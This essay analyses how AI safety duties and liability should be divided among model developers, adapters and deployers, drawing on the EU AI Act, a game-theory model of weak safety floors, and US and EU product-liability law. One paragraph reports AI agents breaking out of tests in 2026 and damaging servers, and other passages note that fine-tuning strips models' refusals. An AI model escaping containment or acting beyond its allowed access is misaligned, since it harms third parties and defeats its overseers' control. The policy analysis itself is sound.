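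Williams and colleagues expect that the law will also have to make developers reduce the risks of other companies' modifications, for example by limiting what customers can change. The main objection, which they acknowledge, is that a developer held responsible for every change other companies make to its model may forbid too many changes. It could rule out medical fine-tuning altogether, and hospitals would lose a useful product because of a risk that a competent software company could have managed. And if a company got round the developer's safeguards anyway, a regulator with power only over developers couldn't act against that company.

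Curl and Rozenshtein argue that interventions generally get blunter as they move upstream. Their chain starts with chip makers, so they count model developers among the more downstream actors, but the same reasoning applies to developers and deployers. A model uses the same ability to write phishing emails and honest advertisements, and detailed knowledge of viruses helps vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. A developer can either weaken such an ability for everyone or leave it in, unless it hosts the model and can vet customers before giving them access.

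How much risk adapters add in practice is uncertain. Williams and colleagues found verified cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove a modification caused the harm, and that journalists tend to report misuse without saying whether anyone had altered the model. The scarcity is a reason not to rush into regulating thousands of adapters, but it is weak evidence that they are safe, given how easily fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals in laboratory tests.

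### The case for regulating uses

The AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 by comparing a general-purpose model to an electric motor. A motor can be used in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thought the law should regulate those products, not the motor. IBM's Christina Montgomery had made a similar request to the Senate in 2023, asking for rules on specific uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason when he vetoed SB 1047, saying the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

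Curl and Rozenshtein cite two more recent advocates. Samuel Carey argued in 2026 that the AI Act's focus on models leaves a "regulatory blind spot", because the risks take shape only in a finished system. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI providers shouldn't be liable when their users break securities law.

Arguments for placing duties downstream assume that whoever knows how a model is used also knows its risks, and the developer often doesn't know how it is used. Rules on use can also be narrow. In one of Curl and Rozenshtein's examples, a platform stops people from making political advertisements with its AI tools but doesn't restrict other political speech. Existing regulators also have much of the expertise needed to oversee particular uses. The FDA, for example, has judged medical products for decades and has never had to judge a tutor or a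 coding assistant.

But someone who understands a use may know little about the model. Curl and Rozenshtein add that somebody has to monitor individual uses, which is hard on a large scale, and that the job may fall to companies that lack the resources or incentives to do it.

Rules on use also depend on users obeying them, and someone trying to make a pathogen won't register as the deployer of a high-risk system. Ng's comparison of AI models to motors fails here because a motor can't provide instructions for building a bomb. The comparison is also weaker than it seems for ordinary machinery, since aircraft engines need their own type certificates.

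### Duties that follow each company's role

BSA wants responsibilities to "fit the role of the company". Each company would have only the duties that its information and its place in the chain allow it to carry out. BSA cites privacy law as a precedent. That law distinguishes the company that decides how and why to use personal data from the contractor that handles the data on the first company's instructions. The principle also suits BSA's members, since none of them would have to answer for another company's part of the work.

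Teichmann proposes four principles for allocating duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Roughly, they concern who could change the outcome, who could foresee the harm, who profits and who has the means to act. The AI Act follows the control principle when it makes a hospital that deploys an AI system responsible for human oversight, because the developer can't assign hospital staff to supervise it.

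The four principles can place the duty on different organizations. In the case of the woman with the heavy arm, the hospital controlled the evening check, the software company was probably best placed to foresee that patients describe heart attacks vaguely, and the developer had by far the most engineers. A legislator who applied all four principles would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

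A further problem with basing duties on control is that companies can choose to give up control. Teichmann uses the principle to explain why the AI Act relaxes some duties for developers that publish their weights. But if duties shrink whenever control does, a company can shed them by publishing a model's weights, even though a dangerous model cannot be recalled once its weights are public. The Act avoids the most serious cases by denying the exemption to models with systemic risk.

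CoSAI takes the simplest position, which is to have "exactly one accountable party per activity". This is a good way to stop companies from blaming one another after an accident, but it is less good at catching mistakes that arise between two activities, as with the power supply for Swissair's entertainment network. A list of owners would have helped in that case only if someone had thought to include the power connection.

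CoSAI's own scheme doesn't always assign responsibility to a single owner. For safety controls on the tools an AI agent uses, it gives primary responsibility to the company that supplies the agent platform and supporting responsibility to the company that builds the application. That seems right, because two independent checks catch more problems than one does.

### The least-cost avoider

Law and economics offers a way to choose between these positions. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) popularized the idea of the least-cost avoider, which is that the law should place responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. If a developer could stop a fault for $10,000 and a software company could stop it for $5,000, the software company should do it. A company that bears the cost of the harm will also look for cheaper precautions that no legislator has thought of.

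Identifying that company is hard in practice. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it. They also cite the health law scholars W. Nicholson Price II and I. Glenn Cohen, who concluded that neither the developer of a medical AI nor the hospital is quite the cheapest avoider.

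Better cost estimates wouldn't fully solve this, because the principle works only when one precaution makes the others unnecessary. Suppose missed emergencies cause $100,000 of harm a year. The developer can halve the harm by training the model on everyday descriptions of symptoms, which costs $10,000. The software company can halve whatever remains by testing the sorter more thoroughly, which costs $5,000.

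| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Software company only | $5,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Both | $15,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |

The software company is the cheaper avoider, but a rule that relies on the company alone wastes $15,000 a year, because a $10,000 improvement by the developer would save the company $25,000 of harm. The company could in theory pay the developer to make the improvement, but a small customer gets the developer's standard terms. If the improvement would help every company that uses the model, each also has a reason to wait for another to pay.

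### How a weak rule can reduce safety

In the table, the developer's precaution has a fixed effect, and only whether anyone pays for it varies. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari used a two-player game to study how a developer would change its own safety work once the law required more from the adapter.

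The developer moves first and raises the model's safety from zero to b0. The adapter then raises it to b1, which can't be lower than b0. Safer products sell better, so revenue equals b1, and in the simplest case the companies split it equally. Each further unit of safety costs more than the last, so the developer pays b0² and the adapter pays (b1 − b0)²:

developer's payoff = b1/2 − b0²

adapter's payoff = b1/2 − (b1 − b0)²

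#### No rules

The developer has to predict what the adapter will do, so the solution starts with the adapter's choice. An extra unit of safety earns the adapter 1/2 and costs it 2(b1 − b0). The adapter stops adding safety when the two are equal, at b1 = b0 + 0.25.

The developer therefore knows that the adapter will add 0.25 whatever the developer does. It chooses b0 to maximise (b0 + 0.25)/2 − b0², which gives b0 = 0.25. The product's safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

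#### A floor for the adapter alone

Now a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 but sets no requirement for the developer. This minimum is below the 0.5 the companies already reach, but it lets the developer invest nothing and leave the adapter to raise safety from 0 to 0.49. That costs the adapter 0.49² = 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in business with a payoff of 0.0049.

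The developer now collects 0.245 without spending anything, up from 0.1875. A small investment wouldn't raise its revenue, because the adapter would still stop at 0.49. The safety rule has reduced safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

Some lower floors reduce safety more. The developer prefers to invest nothing once half the floor exceeds 0.1875, which happens when the floor is above 0.375. A floor just above 0.375 cuts safety by a quarter, while any floor below it has no effect.

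A high floor for the adapter doesn't backfire. If the floor is above 0.5, an adapter that started from zero would lose money and leave, so the developer has to invest enough to keep it in business. With a floor of 1, the developer contributes about 0.29 and safety doubles, but the adapter loses all its profit and the developer earns about 0.41.

#### Floors for both

If the developer must instead reach 0.5 and the adapter 1, each company pays 0.5² = 0.25 and receives 0.5. Each then earns 0.25, more than either earned without rules.

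The two companies would not have reached this outcome through an informal agreement. If the developer invested 0.5 on trust, the adapter would do best by stopping at 0.75. The adapter would then earn 0.3125 and the developer 0.125. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. The floors let each company invest without worrying that the other will take advantage.

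| Floors | Developer's safety (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Adapter 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Adapter 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, adapter 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor for the developer alone also raises safety, because the adapter still adds its 0.25. The developer earns more under either rule that binds only the adapter than with no rules, and it earns least when the rule binds the developer alone. On these numbers, a developer that lobbied for use-based regulation would be acting in its own interest, though its position might also be correct.

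#### The general result

The effect doesn't depend on an equal revenue split. Laufer and colleagues assumed that revenue is proportional to safety and that costs rise with the square of the investment. They proved that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, there is a floor below the unregulated level that reduces safety if it applies only to the adapter. They also proved that a pair of floors slightly above the companies' unregulated levels makes both better off.

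In a second version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well. If a company adds p of performance and s of safety, its cost is

cₚp² + cₛs² + 2cₚₛps

where cₚₛ measures how much work on one makes work on the other more expensive. If each unit of performance earns rₚ and each unit of safety rₛ, some weak floor on the adapter backfires whenever, for both companies,

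cₚₛ < the smallest of √(cₚcₛ), cₚrₛ/rₚ and cₛrₚ/rₛ

The condition is that safety and performance don't interfere with each other so much that a company would rather invest in only one. The proof that minimum safety requirements for both companies can benefit both has a similar condition, which also excludes cases where safety and performance work help each other a great deal.

Laufer and colleagues also checked whether the companies could avoid the problem by negotiating the revenue split after learning of the rule. They simulated 49,686 games using three standard models of bargaining, and weak floors backfired under all three.

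### Testing the assumptions

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that a floor is "weak" in this result if it is no higher than the safety the companies would have reached anyway. Laufer also warns that the game doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. How well it applies to real laws depends on several assumptions.

The equal split probably exaggerates the effect for a single product. If the developer receives a share *s* of the revenue, up to one half, it cuts its investment only when the floor is above 0.5 − *s*/4. For a developer whose fees are 5% of the sorter's revenue, that threshold is 0.4875, and safety could fall by 2.5% at most because the developer was contributing little to begin with.

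But a frontier developer sells to many adapters at once, and the published proofs cover only one. With a second adapter in the equal-split example, the developer earns from two products, so without rules it invests 0.5 and each product reaches 0.75. Suppose a regulator sets a floor of 0.74 for the hospital product and none for the other, perhaps a chatbot that people at home ask about their chest pain. The developer then does best by cutting its investment to 0.25, and the hospital product falls to 0.74 and the chatbot to 0.5. A weak rule in one sector could therefore do most of its harm in a sector it doesn't cover.

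#### Safety as a single number

In the game, the adapter can replace any safety work that the developer skips. That is sometimes realistic, since a software company can add a filter or a nurse's review to make up for a carelessly built model. But the company can't remove a fault it doesn't know about.

The result changes if neither company can do the other's part, so that a product is only as safe as the worse of the two contributions. If the developer did nothing, an adapter could never meet the floor and would leave the market. The developer would then lose revenue, which gives it a reason to keep investing. The floor is therefore most likely to backfire for faults that an adapter can patch at some expense, and least likely to for faults that only the developer can fix. The exception is a fault that the regulator's test doesn't measure, since the adapter can pass without anyone fixing it.

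In the game, adaptation also cannot reduce safety, though it did when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on everyday instructions. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote and leave it for later work. It is a large omission for anyone deciding how to regulate fine-tuning, because a rule on adapters might be worth having just to stop them from making a model less safe.

#### Full compliance

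The analysis assumes that both companies either meet their floors or leave the market, but a real adapter might do neither. Once the developer has invested nothing, an adapter that ignores the 0.49 floor adds its usual 0.25 and earns 0.0625, almost 13 times what it would earn by complying. Safety is then 0.25, half of what it would be without any rule. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, but a regulator watching thousands of adapters can't make punishment very certain.

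#### Customers who pay for safety

Revenue in the game rises with safety. If customers paid only for performance, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, and a weak rule couldn't make things worse. Hospitals probably pay extra for a triage tool that misses fewer emergencies, at least if someone measures the misses. Hardly any customer pays extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Developers work on such refusals for other reasons, such as conviction, reputation and fear of regulation, which the game leaves out. The game therefore applies less to catastrophic misuse than to ordinary product quality.

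#### People outside the deal

The payoffs include only the two companies' money. Safety of 1 maximises their joint profit but isn't necessarily the best level for patients. Suppose each unit of safety is also worth 0.5 to people who aren't party to the sale. The best level for everyone together is then 1.5. With floors of 0.75 and 1.5, each company earns 0.1875, the same as with no rules. If a unit of safety is worth more than 0.5 to outsiders, the best rules leave the companies with less money than no rules would, and they will presumably oppose them. The finding that regulation can benefit both companies is a reason to expect some industry support, but only for rules up to a certain strictness.

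#### One round of play

A regulator might set minimum requirements once and never revise them. The LessWrong essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* considers how a weak law affects the chance of stronger ones. It might make stronger laws easier to imagine, or it might let legislators say that they have dealt with the problem. The essay finds the evidence unclear in both directions. If weak laws do make stronger ones easier to imagine, a rule that slightly reduced safety for two years could still be worth passing.

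### Do developers shift safety work downstream?

No published study seems to have measured whether developers do less safety work when the law regulates the people who adapt their models. The nearest evidence is from Williams and colleagues, who note that some developers disclaim liability for modified versions of their models. But a developer that doesn't want to pay for an adapter's mistakes may still test its own model just as much.

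American medical device law would be a good place to look, because it generally applies to the company that sells the message sorter rather than the one that trained the model. It is hard to say whether this rule is weak in the game's sense, since nobody knows how safe such products would be without the FDA.

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that developers have stopped caring about medical performance. OpenAI, for example, still tested GPT-5 on health conversations. But OpenAI also answers health questions directly through ChatGPT, so it had its own reasons to test. A developer that sold only to other companies would be a better case to examine.

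The AI Act places duties at both levels but does not avoid the problem. From December 2027, a company that builds a high-risk triage system on a model without systemic risk will have to meet accuracy and risk management requirements that don't apply to the model's supplier. Even for the largest models, the Act sets no minimum standard for how well the underlying model recognises a heart attack.

To test the game's prediction, researchers could run the same medical questions through each developer's successive models before and after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, and compare the trend with that in subjects the rules don't cover. If developers were leaving the work to adapters, their models should improve more slowly on the regulated subjects than on the others. A difference could have other causes, such as a change in the training data, so developers' spending on medical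 testing would be better evidence, if a regulator could get them to disclose it.

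## Who pays for harm

Suppose the woman with the heavy arm survives with a damaged heart and wants compensation. The developer, the software company and the hospital may each have contributed, and each will probably blame the others. For products sold after 9 December 2026, EU law will let her claim from the developer and the software company without proving that either was careless. In the United States she would depend mostly on state courts, which are often reluctant to make the supplier of a general-purpose part pay for harm caused by someone else's product. Whoever pays her may then try to recover the money from the others, and the contracts between them will largely determine how much can be recovered.

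### How American courts divide the blame

To prove a design defect, a claimant in most states has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The patient might argue that the developer could have trained the model on everyday descriptions of symptoms. A failure-to-warn claim concerns a danger that the maker knew or should have known about and didn't disclose.

A maker sued over an injury can argue that someone substantially altered the product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The jury put 40% of the blame on the machine's maker and 60% on the plastics company. New York's highest court threw out the claim against the maker because the machine was safe when the maker sold it.

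In *Liriano v. Hobart*, a worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after a supermarket had removed the guard. New York's highest court held in 1998 that Hobart, the manufacturer, could still be liable for not warning against using the grinder without its guard. A federal jury divided the blame between the two companies, putting 5% on Hobart and 95% on the supermarket.

A developer could use the *Robinson* defence if an adapter's fine-tuning had removed a model's refusals. The defence would be weaker if the developer knew that even harmless training data can weaken refusals and hadn't told its customers.

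#### Component makers

The maker of a component is generally liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court sided with DuPont in 1996, reasoning that Teflon was safe for many purposes and that Vitek was responsible for checking that it was suitable for a jaw.

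Like Teflon, a frontier model has thousands of possible uses. But DuPont had not promoted Teflon for jaw implants, whereas some developers publish their models' scores on medical conversations. A developer that advertises such scores would find it harder to argue that the adapter alone chose to use the model in medicine.

#### Warnings to doctors

Under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually has to warn only the doctor, who then advises the patient. The Washington Supreme Court limited this rule in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about the da Vinci surgical robot. It held that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot, even if it had warned the surgeon.

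The rule fits the message sorter badly, because no doctor chooses the sorter for a particular patient. The duty in *Taylor* fits better, since the hospital buys the product and decides whether a nurse checks its output. The RISE Act of 2025, proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis, is closer to the traditional rule. It would shield developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish certain technical information.

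FDA approval can also block a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval rules out most state-law claims about a device's design or warnings. It had held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't rule them out, so a patient could probably still sue over a sorter cleared that way.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adapt their own laws. A sorter sold before then stays under the old rules, probably until someone substantially modifies it.

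A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, a court must consider any failure to prevent that harm when deciding whether the product is defective. The patient could argue that a triage tool is such a product, and the software company couldn't avoid liability simply by listing every possible error in its manual.

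The directive covers software whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but doesn't mention general-purpose models. The developer of the model inside the sorter would most likely count as the maker of a component. The three organisations would then stand as follows:

- The software company is liable for the whole sorter, including the model it chose to build in.
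- The developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the sorter defective. It escapes if it proves that the fault lay in the sorter's design or in the software company's instructions.
- The hospital isn't liable under the directive just for using the sorter. It becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the sorter without the original maker's consent and puts the result into service. It can then escape by proving that the damage came from a part its change didn't affect.

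What counts as "substantial" depends first on product safety law, so disputes over the AI Act's definition will carry over into compensation claims. A hospital that develops its own sorter from a downloaded model is a "manufacturer" from the start, because that term includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

#### Updates and control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. It can't if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and this cause was within its control. It has control if it can still supply updates, or if it authorised or consented to the change. If the software company moved the sorter to a newer model and the sorter began missing heart attacks, the company would be liable for the new fault.

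How this applies to fine-tuning is less clear. A developer that trains an adapter's version of the model on its own servers has arguably consented to the modification. A licence that lets anyone change an open-weight model might also amount to consent, but the directive's preamble says that merely making it technically possible to connect a component isn't enough. The developer also cannot update copies on other people's machines. Courts could reasonably decide this either way.

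The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. It is uncertain whether a large company that gives away model weights could use this exemption, since a product can be free of charge and still commercial under the directive.

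#### Evidence and shared liability

The patient could hardly prove on her own what went wrong inside a model. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused her harm, if she shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

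If the developer and the software company are both liable, she can demand the full amount from either. The hospital's mistakes don't reduce what they owe her. So the software company would have to pay in full for a defective sorter even if a nurse would have caught the error in the evening check that the hospital dropped.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but only for individuals. It excludes property they use only for work and data they use even partly for work. Someone who loses a job offer because software ranked them unfairly has to rely on other laws. So does a patient whose only complaint is that the hospital used a sound product carelessly.

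In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Adapters and developers still face the new product liability rules, so the withdrawal mattered most for claims against deployers such as the hospital.

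The AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026 have revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), says that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have pointed to gaps in the law. He says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The Product Liability Directive would be little help to a company whose servers an agent had damaged during a test, because it doesn't compensate companies for their own losses and a developer can escape liability by proving that it never put the model on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the AI Act is sufficient, but the Act has no compensation scheme for victims.

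### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One American case came close to testing whether a company behind a model is liable for another company's product. Two former Google engineers founded Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son became dependent on the app and died by suicide in 2024.

In May 2025, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including those against Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) treats the app as a product where her claims concern its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concern the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

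The court applied the rule on component makers to Google. If Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had already made public, Google wouldn't have supplied a component. But Garcia alleged that Google had built the original version of the model itself, and that the app couldn't have existed without the specialised chips in Google's cloud. The judge found these allegations enough to support the claim that Google had substantially participated. She contrasted this with a case in which a seat maker had designed seats with a car company, which wasn't enough to count as substantial participation.

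The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. To show the actual knowledge this claim requires, Garcia relied on research by Google's staff into the dangers of such models. A developer's internal safety research could therefore become evidence against it, which gives companies an incentive to avoid such research. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reports that Google denied having made the app or any part of it.

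The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided the case, and the court dismissed it, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court papers didn't disclose the terms. The earlier ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it gives future plaintiffs an argument to copy. A developer that sells standard access to its model would be in a better position than Google was, while one whose engineers helped build the sorter would be in a worse one.

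Deployers have been easier to hold responsible for what their AI tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer answers for it as a company answers for its employees. This would help a patient harmed by a hospital's AI, who knows which hospital she wrote to but may never have heard of the developer. But if she could claim only against the hospital, it would have to pay for faults it had no way to find.

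### Liability bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts doubt that current law makes them liable. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acted on its own, and the law doesn't settle whether the developer or its business customer is to blame. Stanciuc also cites Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable.

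Three proposals would change this, but Congress has passed none of them. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. Deployers would be liable only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains, so the patient could probably still sue the hospital for ordinary negligence.

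The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, covers only hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable in civil and criminal law. A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a different test for each. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. This puts the heavier burden on the developer, which seems right because the ability to hack comes from the model, but an operator could protect itself by not asking what its agent can do.

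Hawley promoted this approach at a Senate hearing on 30 September. His call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is stricter. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that taking reasonable care would be no defence. In that respect the bill resembles the EU directive.

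### How contracts move the cost

A company that has paid the patient can often seek a contribution from others at fault, but its contracts may limit this. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 offered their services "as is" and capped liability, with some exceptions, at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The developers promised to defend customers mainly against intellectual property claims. OpenAI's terms also required customers to cover third-party claims over the applications those customers built.

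Suppose the software company pays a developer $30,000 a year on terms like these, and a court orders the company to pay the patient $1.5 million because the model was at fault. The company could recover at most $30,000, or 2%, from the developer. If the patient sued the developer instead, the developer could try to make the software company reimburse it. Either way, the software company could end up paying nearly all the damages.

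Open-weight licences can be just as one-sided. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 disclaims liability and requires users to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model.

These terms don't bind the patient, who never signed them. The EU directive forbids companies to limit their liability towards an injured person but leaves claims between companies largely to national law. It does let a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software supplier, but that doesn't help the sorter's maker, which is a small customer of a very large supplier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations", so its sponsors evidently expect developers to use contracts to limit their liability.

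Insurance may not cover the harm. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, and these can apply to bodily injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy. Insurance for technology companies' professional mistakes often already excludes bodily injury. A company could therefore hold both general liability and professional insurance and have no cover when its AI misses a heart attack. Specialist insurers have started to sell AI cover, but a hospital should ask to see the policy before relying on it.

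### One missed heart attack, three causes

| Cause | Who pays in the EU | Who pays in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The original model misreads everyday descriptions of symptoms | The software company, and the developer if the model itself was defective | Probably the software company, and the developer if the model was defective or it helped to build the sorter |
| The software company's training data taught the sorter the mistake | The software company | Probably the software company |
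| The hospital dropped the evening check | The hospital under national law, and the software company if the sorter was also defective | The hospital, and perhaps the software company if it didn't warn that the check was essential |

The table is for a sorter that reached the EU market after 9 December 2026. The hospital could take the software company's place in the second row if it had retrained the sorter itself.

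The first cause leads to the hardest argument. A model can be poor at triage without being defective, just as Teflon was suitable for frying pans but not for jaw implants. The developer would cite any documents that excluded medical use, and the patient would cite the developer's advertising. If the developer has since retired the model, an EU court could order it to disclose old test results but couldn't restore the model to rerun her message.

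If the harm came from the third cause, the hospital may have to pay alone. If the instructions required a nurse to read every "this week" message by the evening, and the sorter's error rate was reasonable with that check in place, the product wasn't defective. The software company would have a harder time arguing this if it had sold the sorter as a way to save nurses' time.

In every case the patient can claim only for the harm the delay caused. She would have had a heart attack whatever the label said, so she needs medical evidence that earlier treatment would have left her heart in better condition.

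### When the adapter can't pay

Winning a lawsuit against the software company won't help the patient if the company has no money, as Vitek's patients discovered. A company that can't pay also has too little reason to be careful. Suppose it has assets of $1 million and a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the company can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is $20,000. Better testing that removes the risk for $50,000 a year would prevent more harm than it costs, but the company would lose money by paying for it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

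The EU directive partly solves this by letting the patient claim full damages from the developer when both companies are liable. Most American states have limited that kind of joint liability. If a jury in one of those states awarded $3 million and put 20% of the blame on the developer, the patient might collect $600,000 from it and nothing from the bankrupt software company. If the developer isn't liable because the adapter's training caused the fault, the patient can't collect from it under either system.

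Making developers pay for harm whenever an adapter is insolvent would close the gap and give developers a reason to check who their customers are. They might also refuse to sell to small medical companies. DuPont won almost all of its implant cases but spent heavily defending them, and it stopped supplying many makers of permanent implants, as did other suppliers. Congress responded in 1998 by shielding suppliers of implant materials and parts from most such suits. This helped keep materials available but did nothing for patients whose implant maker had gone bankrupt.

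Compulsory insurance looks like a better first step. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 million would charge the software company much less once it had done the $50,000 of testing. US airlines must already carry liability insurance, and EU medical device law requires manufacturers to have financial cover suited to the device's risk and the company's size. That rule would apply to a sorter that counts as a medical device, but the AI Act has no equivalent for other high-risk systems. A legal requirement would also achieve little if insurers refused to sell the cover.

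A compensation fund could pay patients when no insurer or company does. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault schemes as a way to pay victims quickly without establishing blame. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. The EU directive lets member states use such funds when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably financed without public money. A flat levy on AI companies would cover payments to patients but wouldn't reward a developer for making its model safer. To do that, the levy would have to rise with the harm each company's products cause.
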